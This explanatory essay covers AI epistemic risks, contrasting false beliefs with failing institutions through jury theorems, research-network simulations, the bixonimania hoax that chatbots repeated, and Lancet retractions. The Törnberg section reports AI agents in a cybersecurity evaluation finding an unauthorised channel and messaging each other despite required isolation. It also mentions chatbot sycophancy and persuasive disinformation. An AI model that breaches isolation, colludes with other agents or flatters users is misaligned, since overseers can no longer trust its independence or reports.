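# False beliefs and failing epistemic institutions: two kinds of damage AI could do to what societies know

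## False beliefs and failing institutions: two kinds of damage

Epistemic risks from AI are ways that artificial intelligence could leave a society knowing less, or knowing it less reliably, than it otherwise would. Researchers use the phrase for quite different things: a chatbot that talks someone into a conspiracy theory, a flood of machine-written manuscripts that swamps a journal's reviewers, a student who can no longer work a problem without help. Most of the worries are that AI can leave people believing false things, or that it can weaken the organised practices, such as science, journalism, courts and expert review, that find and correct false beliefs.

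Suppose a million people in one country come to believe, falsely, that a vaccine causes infertility, but the country's medical journals work well. Researchers run trials, reviewers read manuscripts carefully, editors retract papers exposed as fraudulent, and regulators act on the trial results. A neighbouring country has the opposite problem. Nearly everyone there holds correct beliefs about the vaccine because they learned them years ago, when the journals were good, but the journals have since stopped catching errors. Reviewers approve papers with little scrutiny, and the journals would publish an invented trial of the next vaccine just as they would a real one.

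A survey taken today would make the misled country look far worse off than the one with the broken journals. The false claim does real harm, because some of the million will refuse the vaccine and some of those will fall ill. But that country can still establish that the claim is false and tell people so. In the country with the broken journals, people are right about the old vaccine largely because they inherited the correct belief, and surveys will show nothing wrong until a new question comes up that nobody can reliably answer.

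*Belief content* is what people hold to be true on a given question, as opposed to how they came to believe it. An *epistemic institution* is an organised practice, with roles, rules and funding, that produces, checks and corrects claims. *Content damage* is an increase in false beliefs, or a loss of true ones, among individuals. Someone who used to know that a vaccine was safe and is now unsure has suffered content damage, even without coming to believe anything false. *Institutional damage* is a loss of an epistemic institution's capacity to find and correct errors. *Error correction* means both detecting a false claim and removing it from what people believe and act on. If a journal retracts a paper but doctors keep prescribing on the basis of it, the error has been detected but not corrected.

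### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers drew a version of this distinction well before language models existed. For most of its history, epistemology dealt with individual thinkers and their evidence. From the mid-1980s, Alvin Goldman and other philosophers extended it to social practices, asking whether each practice tends to lead people to the truth. The 2015 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) follows Goldman in dividing the field into three branches. One assesses the beliefs individuals form by relying on what other people tell them, as when a woman learns from her neighbour what happened on her doorstep while she was out. Another assesses the judgments of groups, such as courts and scientific panels. The third assesses institutions and systems by how a society's choice of one arrangement over another affects truth and error.

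Goldman calls that last branch "systems-oriented". *Systems-oriented social epistemology* (Goldman 2010) treats institutions as "epistemic engines" and compares them by output, for example adversarial trials with inquisitorial ones, and traditional journalism with the blogosphere. This means an institution can be good or bad regardless of what anyone currently believes. A court that decided cases by tossing coins would be a bad court even if it got every verdict right this week.

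The definitions above follow Goldman in holding that there is a fact of the matter about the vaccine, and so an error for a reviewer to catch or miss. In the 1970s and 1980s, sociologists of science such as Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar instead described facts as things that scientists construct, and saw little value in truth as a standard. On that view, it is hard to say what a failing journal is failing to do.

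People who plan for crises reached a similar position out of practical concerns. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a notion of epistemic security. By its definition, a society is epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. The definition leaves out how many true beliefs citizens hold, though that is presumably why anyone cares about these processes.

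The report came out in October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and is based on workshops. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, describes how researchers and invited professionals worked through six hypothetical crises, including a global health emergency, an economic collapse and a state campaign of fake news. For each, they mapped who would try to interfere, who would respond, and where the flow of information could break. In one scenario, which they called "epistemic babble", the general population has lost the ability to tell truth from fiction. The scenario contains no particular lie. Losing that ability is a different problem from believing a falsehood, and arguably a worse one.

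Four themes recurred in the workshops. Adversaries and people who simply make mistakes can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Abundant information divides people's attention, so essential messages don't reach those who need them. Insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them. The technologies that pass information along also make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. Only some of this concerns false claims themselves. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* makes seven recommendations and warns against treating the threats as a "laundry list" with one narrow fix for each, because fixing one weakness can create another. That seems right, but workshops on imagined crises can only show where a system might fail, and they don't estimate how often or how badly it does.

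The term has since loosened. A later project by Demos, a British think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute describes epistemic security as a society's collective ability to produce and exchange reliable information. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*, on the same project, counts digital platforms and messaging apps among the "epistemic systems", alongside journalism and scientific research. This is reasonable for planning, since a rumour about a flood will travel by messaging app. But it obscures that a newspaper and a group chat can fail in different ways, because only the newspaper has an editor whose job includes printing corrections.

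Writers on catastrophic risk call this worry "eroded epistemics". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, discusses it mainly in terms of persuasive AI: systems that generate personalised disinformation in bulk, exploit their users' trust, and could let a few actors control which information counts as trustworthy. The disinformation would be content damage, while control over what counts as trustworthy would be institutional damage, or close to it. A society could suffer this institutional damage even if most of what people read remained true.

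Later work has focused more on gradual damage that has no single culprit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, distinguishes "epistemic erosion" from censorship and propaganda, whose methods people can identify. In epistemic erosion, many small uses of AI, each sensible on its own, together undermine shared knowledge, and the volume of generated material outgrows people's capacity to verify it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the distinction between content and institutions. It separates "local" threats to individual reasoners from "global" threats to collective rationality, and argues that each worsens the other because a society divides the work of reasoning among its members and depends on all of them to keep asking where beliefs came from.

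### Three mechanisms

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) brings much of this work together. The paper has thirty authors, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the misinformation researchers David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. It names three mechanisms by which AI could cause epistemic decline across a society: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. These mechanisms classify the risks by how AI does the harm. Separating false beliefs from failing institutions adds a further distinction, based on what is harmed, and the three mechanisms do not map neatly onto it.

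Persuasion is easy to classify as content damage. Yang and colleagues include both deliberate misuse, such as manipulating voters or radicalising people, and unintended harm, such as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is using them. In either case, a person leaves a conversation believing something false, or believing it more firmly, and the damage adds up one person at a time. It becomes institutional damage if the people persuaded run or fund an institution, or if the falsehood is about the institution itself.

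Cognitive offloading is the use of anything outside the head, such as a shopping list, to save mental work. The worry about AI is that people hand over reasoning as well as remembering. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who have had AI help give up sooner and do worse when they work alone. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines a special case, in which someone endorses a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. The paper distinguishes assisted offloading, where the user works through reasons and comparisons that the system supplies, from automated offloading, where the user takes much less part in forming the belief. It also distinguishes offloading that changes a single decision, such as where to shop, from offloading that alters many related beliefs.

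None of this necessarily damages the content of people's beliefs, since a person who accepts a correct answer from an AI holds a true belief. That person has lost some skill at checking claims, which is neither a belief nor an institution. The kind of damage that follows depends on who lost the skill. An ordinary reader who can no longer weigh claims will probably come to hold false beliefs later. When a referee, editor or judge can no longer weigh claims, their institution has lost some of its capacity to correct errors, even if every belief in circulation is still true. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* presents its results as evidence for a "gradual disempowerment" hypothesis, which holds that lasting AI use displaces human participation over time. But it measured individuals, and the step from weaker individuals to weaker institutions remains a conjecture.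 *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) takes the conjecture further, describing a possible scenario in which humans find whole fields of knowledge largely inscrutable and depend entirely on AI agents as the experts.

Feedback loops are the most clearly institutional of these mechanisms. People learn from AI systems, the systems learn from what people and other systems write, and the shared range of ideas gets narrower. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes how this could produce "monocultures". If most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, they will tend to frame problems in the same way and look for evidence in the same places. Errors then become harder to correct, because correction depends on somebody having looked elsewhere. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in the 1990s that diversity within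 scientific communities helps them find the truth, and the same reasoning applies here. If three referees all put a manuscript to the same model and adopt its opinion, the editor has something close to one review, and a survey of beliefs would not detect the loss of independent judgment.

Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another. This is plausible, since a person out of practice at checking claims should be easier to persuade, but that is an assumption. The paper argues from risk and does not forecast that societies will know less. It collects the early evidence for each mechanism, treats homogenisation as something AI already drives and fragmentation as something that may follow, and urges action before the capacity to respond has worn away. Yang and colleagues also think that AI could improve how people reason to an unprecedented degree, but that this "will not happen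 by default".

### Trust is a belief too

The two kinds of damage interact, mainly because trust in an institution is itself a belief. People can be right or wrong about whether medical journals are reliable, for example, and a skilled liar can change their minds.

Beliefs about which sources to trust matter a great deal because hardly anyone can check things personally. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and believe in both on the word of others. The same goes for vaccines. If a campaign convinces the public that sound journals are corrupt, the immediate harm is one false belief per person, but the journals also become less able to correct errors. They can still detect errors but can no longer remove them from what people believe. CSER described this happening during the pandemic, when inaccurate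 information and the silencing of important sources lowered trust in health authorities and slowed the public response.

Failing institutions can also cause false beliefs. When a journal stops catching errors, readers who keep trusting it accept false claims, even though trusting it used to serve them well. They would now be right to distrust it. Whether a rise or fall in public trust is good or bad therefore depends on whether the institution deserves that trust at the time.

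The distinction is worth keeping, mostly for practical reasons, even though the two kinds of damage often affect each other. Telling a million people the truth about a vaccine does nothing to repair a failing journal, and people may stay misled for years even when a journal has excellent referees. The two kinds of damage also differ in their remedies, in how quickly a society is likely to recover, and in what evidence would show whether anything has gone wrong. Five questions can be used to identify these differences in any particular case.

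1. **What does the damage hit?** It may be belief content, an institution's capacity to correct errors, or both. Where it is both, the order matters, because a false belief about an institution calls for a different response from an institution that has earned its bad name.
2. **How does AI do it?** An answer should give the steps, and should say what AI adds. Propaganda, forged documents and careless referees are all older than computers, so the addition may be only a lower price or a greater volume. That can still be enough to overwhelm people who check claims by hand.
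3. **How large is the measured effect?** A change in survey answers minutes after talking to a chatbot is one sort of measurement, and a change in how many people get vaccinated a year later is another. For some cases there is a mechanism and no number.
4. **What corrects it, and how fast?** Somebody has to notice the error, and the people who rely on it have to stop. A correction can be accurate and still come too late for the decision it bears on.
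5. **What would reveal it?** For false beliefs a well-designed survey may do. For a journal, one would have to do something like submit manuscripts with known errors in them and count how many the referees catch.

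## Simulated research groups: when accurate members make an inaccurate group

A survey can show how many people are right about a question, but a court or a scientific panel also has to combine its members' opinions into one conclusion. That conclusion can become less accurate even as every member becomes more accurate. *Truth-tracking* is the tendency of a group's conclusions to follow the facts, however accurate its members are. An eighteenth-century theorem about juries provides the simplest illustration of how a group's truth-tracking can differ from its members' accuracy.

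### A hundred and one voters and one adviser

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It describes a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. The votes are also independent, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

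If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among eleven about 75%, and among 101 about 98%.

If all 101 voters instead adopt the answer of the same adviser, human or machine, who is right 80% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the 101 votes are now copies of one opinion, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. The group's error rate has risen from about 2% to 20%, even though each voter's has halved.

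A voter who disagrees with the adviser is sensible to switch, because the adviser is right in about 73% of such disagreements. But the group becomes less accurate because the private judgments of voters who switch are no longer counted. If everyone had voted before hearing the adviser, and the adviser had then cast one extra vote, the majority's accuracy would have stayed at about 98%.

Most people don't copy an adviser every time. The table shows what happens to the same 101 voters if each follows the adviser with some probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment.

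| Chance that a voter follows the adviser | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% |
| 30% | 66% | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time voters follow the adviser 30% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, only voters who ignored the advice can be right, and only 60% of those are. So a large group reaches the right answer only if more than five-sixths of its voters ignore the advice, since 60% of five-sixths is one half. A large enough group is still almost certain to be right if fewer than one voter in six follows the adviser, but above that share it is wrong about as often as the adviser. The limit is higher for more accurate voters. If each were right 80% of the time alone, it would be three in eight.

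These numbers exaggerate the danger in two ways. First, small groups gain from copying. At these accuracies, an independent majority becomes more accurate than the adviser only at about seventeen voters, so an editor with three referees would do better if all of them copied the adviser. Second, real votes were never fully independent. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters influencing one another but does not make their votes statistically independent, because they share evidence, concepts, methods and even the heat of the room. One convincing but lying witness, for example, can mislead a whole jury. The entry therefore considers the theorem's prediction of near-infallible crowds untenable. A group that already relied on the same few sources was never 98% accurate, so it has less to lose from a common adviser.

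A standard way to deal with shared influences is to hold them fixed. If we count only the cases where the adviser is wrong, the votes in the table are independent again. But if voters follow the adviser 20% of the time, each is right in only 48% of those cases, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension, because holding enough fixed to make votes independent usually means that in some situations the typical voter is right less than half the time.

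### Researchers who stop looking

Condorcet's jurors vote once on the evidence they have, whereas researchers keep working, and their current beliefs affect what evidence they collect next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman studied how this affects a group, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced in 1998.

He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. They give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that is 40% likely if the treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse. All four hear about both results and update by Bayes' rule, the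 standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now think the old treatment is more likely to be better, so nobody tests the new one again. Since they learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one, they never discover that it is better.

The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have stayed at about 56% and she would have run another trial, which might have exposed the error.

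The full simulation repeats this process with more researchers:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
2. Each tries the treatment they currently favour and records the results.
3. Each updates on their own results and on those of their neighbours, meaning the colleagues whose work they can see.
4. The cycle repeats until everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

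Zollman made the new treatment the better one and ran the simulation 10,000 times for each arrangement of researchers. In a "cycle", they sit in a ring and each sees only the two beside them. A "wheel" is the same ring, except that one researcher is also connected to everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone is connected to everyone else. The cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the order for speed was the reverse. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six researchers and found that those with a smaller share of the possible connections were generally more reliable.

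Dense networks settle faster because each result influences every researcher, and they reach the wrong conclusion more often for the same reason. After a run of disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable six-person network. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. In a sparse network, misleading results reach only a few researchers at first, so others keep collecting the data that could correct them.

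The history of stomach ulcers looks a lot like this. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid, and few took the bacterial hypothesis seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right. Each researcher who believed Palmer had responded reasonably to a large and careful study. Still, this is one case, and it is well known partly because it fits the model so well.

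In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers can consider any success rate for a treatment, where the earlier model allowed only two. Each researcher starts with an imaginary record of successes and failures, adds the real ones, and takes the overall share of successes as the estimate. Researchers with longer imaginary records are more stubborn, because real results change their estimates less. Sparse networks again did better when researchers were easily persuaded. When researchers were very stubborn, the complete network did best, because stubbornness already kept the alternatives under study. Stubborn researchers who also saw little of one another's work often failed to agree.

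### How often the effect appears

Zollman's original simulations gave the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, and much of the advantage he found for sparse networks depends on that difference being so small. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model over a much wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points once the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

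The effect is also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the group found the better treatment in 100% of runs when connected in a cycle and in 99.12% when connected in a complete network. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20, and few people would wait about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

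Zollman had written that the networks keep the same order at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse in this model, but at most settings they could not detect a difference between the networks. The effect appears when learning is hard, with few researchers, little data per round, and two options that are nearly as good as each other. They conclude that the effect deserves less worry in real communities than Zollman's readers tended to give it, because nobody knows which settings match which community. They also describe related models in which communication helps, including one where researchers regularly try the option they think is worse and another where biased participants try to sway everyone else.

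This reply seems right. On easy questions, a research community that shares everything will learn faster. The risk is mainly in small fields that study subtle effects with little data. Even there, restricting communication is a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some researchers persist with unfashionable options, or to demand more data before anyone treats a question as settled. Both approaches keep researchers exploring alternatives without hiding good evidence from anyone.

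### Good rules for one person and good rules for a group

In Zollman's model, the group can fail even though everyone reasons correctly from what they see. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks asked how general this is in *The Independence Thesis* (2011). The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one. They called a method of inquiry good if the chance of choosing the best option approaches 100% as inquiry continues. They then proved that a method can be good for a lone researcher but not for a group, and vice versa.

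Suppose a psychologist is choosing which of several theories to test. In round n, she tests a random theory with probability about 1/n, and otherwise tests whichever has done best so far. Working alone, she succeeds because she never stops retesting neglected theories. Her random tests become rarer, but their expected number, roughly 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit.

Suppose she also explores less when she has seen more evidence. Her exploration rate is now 1/n raised to a power equal to the number of experiments she has seen, including her own, divided by the number she has run herself. If she works alone, the power is 1 and nothing changes. With one equally busy colleague, it is 2. Since 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to less than 1, she can now expect to run fewer than one random test in the rest of her career. If her colleague follows the same rule, both may stop exploring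 while the best theory lies neglected, because each reasonably counted the other's work as a reason to explore less.

A group can also succeed when its members might fail alone. Suppose a psychologist tests her favourite theory with probability 1/n and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she can get stuck, because she never tests a theory that is neither her favourite nor the current leader. But a connected community of such psychologists succeeds if every theory is the favourite of at least one of them, because someone keeps testing the best theory, her neighbours notice the results, and the news spreads.

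Individual and group accuracy can diverge only so far. Some methods lead a researcher to the best option whatever their neighbours do, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues proved that a group in which everyone uses such methods succeeds too. All these theorems concern what happens eventually, so they cannot be used to estimate how many years a field might spend on the wrong theory.

The claim that irrational members can make a rational group is also harder to establish outside a model. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about real-world examples. They argue that information cascades, in which people set aside their own evidence and follow those who chose before them, are better understood as a way of cooperating to find things out. Behaviour that looks irrational in one person may be a reasonable contribution to the joint effort. Their argument doesn't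 undermine the other half of the thesis, that rational members can make an irrational group. That half matters more for AI, since the worry is about sensible people who all consult the same source.

A recurring idea in this literature is transient diversity, meaning that a group keeps several options open for a time before settling on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated factors help groups solve problems in this way, including people's reluctance to change course, noise in communication and sparse networks. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the same mechanisms can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

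### When the shared adviser is an AI model

An AI model that everyone in a field consults could reduce this diversity by replacing many separate judgments with one, like Condorcet's adviser. It could also act like a very well-connected colleague. Bala and Goyal found that an infinitely long line of researchers, each seeing only those on either side, was certain to reach the right answer under mild assumptions. Adding a small "royal family" whose results everyone could see removed that certainty, because unlucky results from the family could mislead everyone at once.

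*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for an individual to rely on a better judge: if a system reliably outperforms someone, that person will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in their own reasons can only lower their accuracy. Lange rejects full deference, partly because AI systems' reasoning is opaque and they give few visible signs of failure. He proposes that people treat an AI system's output as one strong reason among others, and withhold deference when, for instance, the question falls outside the system's tested domain or a comparably reliable authority disagrees.

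That is sensible advice for one person, but it may not protect a group. A voter who is right 60% of the time and correctly weighs their own opinion against that of an adviser who is right 80% of the time will always side with the adviser, as the 73% figure above implies. The 101 votes are then the same as if everyone had blindly copied the adviser. Lange would also have users hold back from deferring when they have evidence that the system probably did not consider. If voters treated their own judgments as such evidence, they would stay independent, but each would go back to being right 60% of the time.

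Adding more AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) applies the worry about monocultures to groups of AI agents, whose agreement is weak evidence if they share a model. Fast communication between them can then amplify an early mistake, much as in Zollman's dense networks. The feedback loops that Yang and colleagues describe would make the agents' errors more alike over time. Törnberg also cites emerging evidence that AI raises scientific output while narrowing what researchers collectively explore. This narrowing is a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that researchers are making the same errors.

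How much Törnberg's mechanism matters depends on how often people or systems are wrong on the same questions. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will both be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20% if both copy the same model. Their average accuracy is 80% either way, so scoring reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference. An experiment would have to give some groups a shared model and others none, ask everyone the same questions, and count the shared errors. Törnberg proposes a broader version for AI agents, in which matched populations work under different institutional rules.

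Some of his suggested safeguards would keep judgments separate in the meantime. Reviewers would record their assessments before seeing anyone else's, and editors would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. But requiring separation does not guarantee it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting their results as 1,200 independent findings would have greatly overstated the evidence.

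## An invented disease and how false claims get corrected

Chatbots and researchers that draw on the same web pages can repeat the same error without communicating. In early 2024 a team in Sweden led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and described it online to see whether AI systems would treat it as real. The condition supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long at screens.

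She wanted a demonstration for her students, few of whom knew where a language model's training data comes from. She explained in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages in bulk since 2007. She expected a claim to look credible if it came from a named university researcher and also appeared on a few blogs. Before starting, she asked doctors and patients how to keep the experiment harmless.

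Starting in March 2024, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and then two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. The first paper appeared on 26 April and the second in May. Anyone who read the papers would have seen that they were a joke. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name Google Translate renders as "the Lying Loser", of Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. Neither the university nor the city exists. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, including its fifty patients, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The disease's name was also a clue, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions and this one supposedly caused sore eyelids.

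### From a blog post to a medical journal

Chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Another chatbot put its prevalence at one person in 90,000.

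*Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, thirteen days before the first preprint. If that date is right, Copilot probably relied on the blog posts, although commentators have mostly blamed the preprints, which looked like medical research. Copilot could have found the posts by searching the web while answering, without having been trained on them. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that a couple of blog posts had any effect.

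However, academic formatting does seem to help falsehoods get past language models. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a much larger test, in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts, some containing false medical claims. The models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

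It is hard to say how many people the chatbots misled about bixonimania. Some of the answers came from asking about the disease by name, and a system that searches for an invented word will find only the pages where it was invented. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms instead, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. Few ordinary users would have got that far, and nobody appears to have counted those who did.

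The claim went further among researchers. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* that November. The three dermatologists found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens. In discussing this, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited a source for it. The invented disease fitted their finding, which may be why neither they nor the reviewers questioned it.

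Some biomedical papers cite works that do not exist, as *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but the bixonimania preprints were real documents. Anyone who looked up the reference would have found a paper with a title and authors, and would have had to open it and read a few lines to find the problem.

The dermatologists repeated the falsehood after chatbots had begun spreading it, but they may have found the preprint without a chatbot's help. Osmanovic Thunström thinks chatbots treated the condition as more credible once the dermatologists had named it in a peer-reviewed journal. This is plausible, though she offers no measurements from before and after the citation.

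*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief wrote that the study contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the staff no longer had confidence in its accuracy or provenance. The dermatologists disagreed with the retraction. The editor did not explain what had prompted it, but Stokel-Walker's report appeared about a week later. As far as the public record shows, the hoax became widely known because its inventor disclosed it.

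Chatbots have since improved, at least on this disease. Around the time of the *Nature* report, Perplexity was still describing bixonimania as an emerging condition, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or a fringe idea. A few weeks later, Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* tested Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT with questions about dark circles and itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania, and when asked about it by name, all three answered that it was not a real disease. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, OpenAI said its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google blamed older models.

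That may be true, but these answers are weak evidence for it. By then, a search for bixonimania would have turned up news articles explaining the hoax, so a chatbot could have answered correctly even if its judgment hadn't improved since 2024. A fairer test would use an invented disease that no journalist has written about.

### Thirteen days and twelve years

The *correction time* of a false claim is the time from its appearance until decision-makers stop relying on it. Retraction dates measure this only roughly, since readers may abandon a paper before it is retracted or keep believing it afterwards. But the dates are easy to compare, and two papers in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, show how widely they vary.

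On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. The study claimed to cover about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, using records from Surgisphere, a small American company. It reported more deaths among patients who took the drug. Within a week, more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter listing problems with the data. *The Guardian* reported that the study counted more Covid deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere then refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset. Three of the four authors withdrew their support, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June. By then, the World Health Organization had paused and resumed its own trial of the drug.

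*The Lancet* took almost twelve years to retract the other paper. In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, and raised the possibility of a link to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Epidemiologists tested the idea fairly quickly. In 2002, Madsen and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, among over half a million children in Denmark, autism was no more common in those who had been vaccinated. In 2004, the journalist Brian Deer revealed in *The Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money through lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers. Ten co-authors then retracted the suggestion of a link. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper itself until February 2010, days after Britain's General Medical Council had found Wakefield guilty of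 dishonesty and other misconduct.

Access to data explains some of the difference. Outsiders never saw Surgisphere's records, but they could compare its totals with public death counts. The company's refusal to share the records then counted heavily against it. Wakefield relied on the medical histories of twelve children, which outsiders could not lawfully inspect. The General Medical Council had access to these histories, and its hearings made much of their content public.

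The critics of the Surgisphere paper also had an urgent reason to read it closely. Many were running or advising trials of hydroxychloroquine and had to decide at once whether to stop. Most of Wakefield's many critics set out to test whether the vaccine caused autism, and much of the work of checking whether he had reported his patients' cases honestly fell to one journalist. Bixonimania was easier to catch than either error, since its authors had admitted in the methods section that they had made it up. It survived because nobody had a reason to check a mild eyelid condition that appeared in one sentence of one paper and affected no drug trial or vaccination campaign.

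Criticism also has to reach someone who can act on it. In 2020, the critics could post a letter online that journalists and editors would read the same day. In 2004, Deer could publish in a national newspaper, and *The Lancet*'s editor had the power to retract, but the journal waited for an official body to establish the facts. That caution is understandable, because an editor who retracts on accusation alone could be bullied into withdrawing sound work, but it delayed the retraction by six years.

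This system doesn't work well for chatbots. When *Cureus* retracted the dermatologists' study, it published a dated notice that other researchers can find and cite. A company that fixes a chatbot's answer usually publishes no such notice and doesn't tell the people who received the old answer. Törnberg proposes a better record for research by AI agents. It would keep a paper's publication separate from the current standing of its claims, and link each correction to later work that relied on the contested finding. A similar record would have led readers from the preprint's withdrawal to the *Cureus* study.

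### Why fallible people can afford errors

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. He thought they needed both, since the meaning of facts is seldom clear until people argue about it. A person is entitled to confidence in an opinion if they have invited everyone to attack it and it has survived. If they silence the critics instead, the opinion may still be true, but they have lost the main reason for relying on it.

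Karl Popper made a similar argument about science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of favourable observations can prove a general theory, but a contrary one can refute it. Scientists should therefore state theories in a form that could turn out to be wrong, and then try hard to refute them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he extended the idea to politics. Because any method of choosing rulers will sometimes choose bad ones, he thought it more important to limit the harm they can do and to be able to remove them without violence.

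Both arguments start from the premise that nobody can screen out every error in advance. If that is right, a society's knowledge depends heavily on what happens after an error gets through. *The Lancet* failed to screen out either paper, but in 2020 the people around the journal corrected the error in under two weeks.

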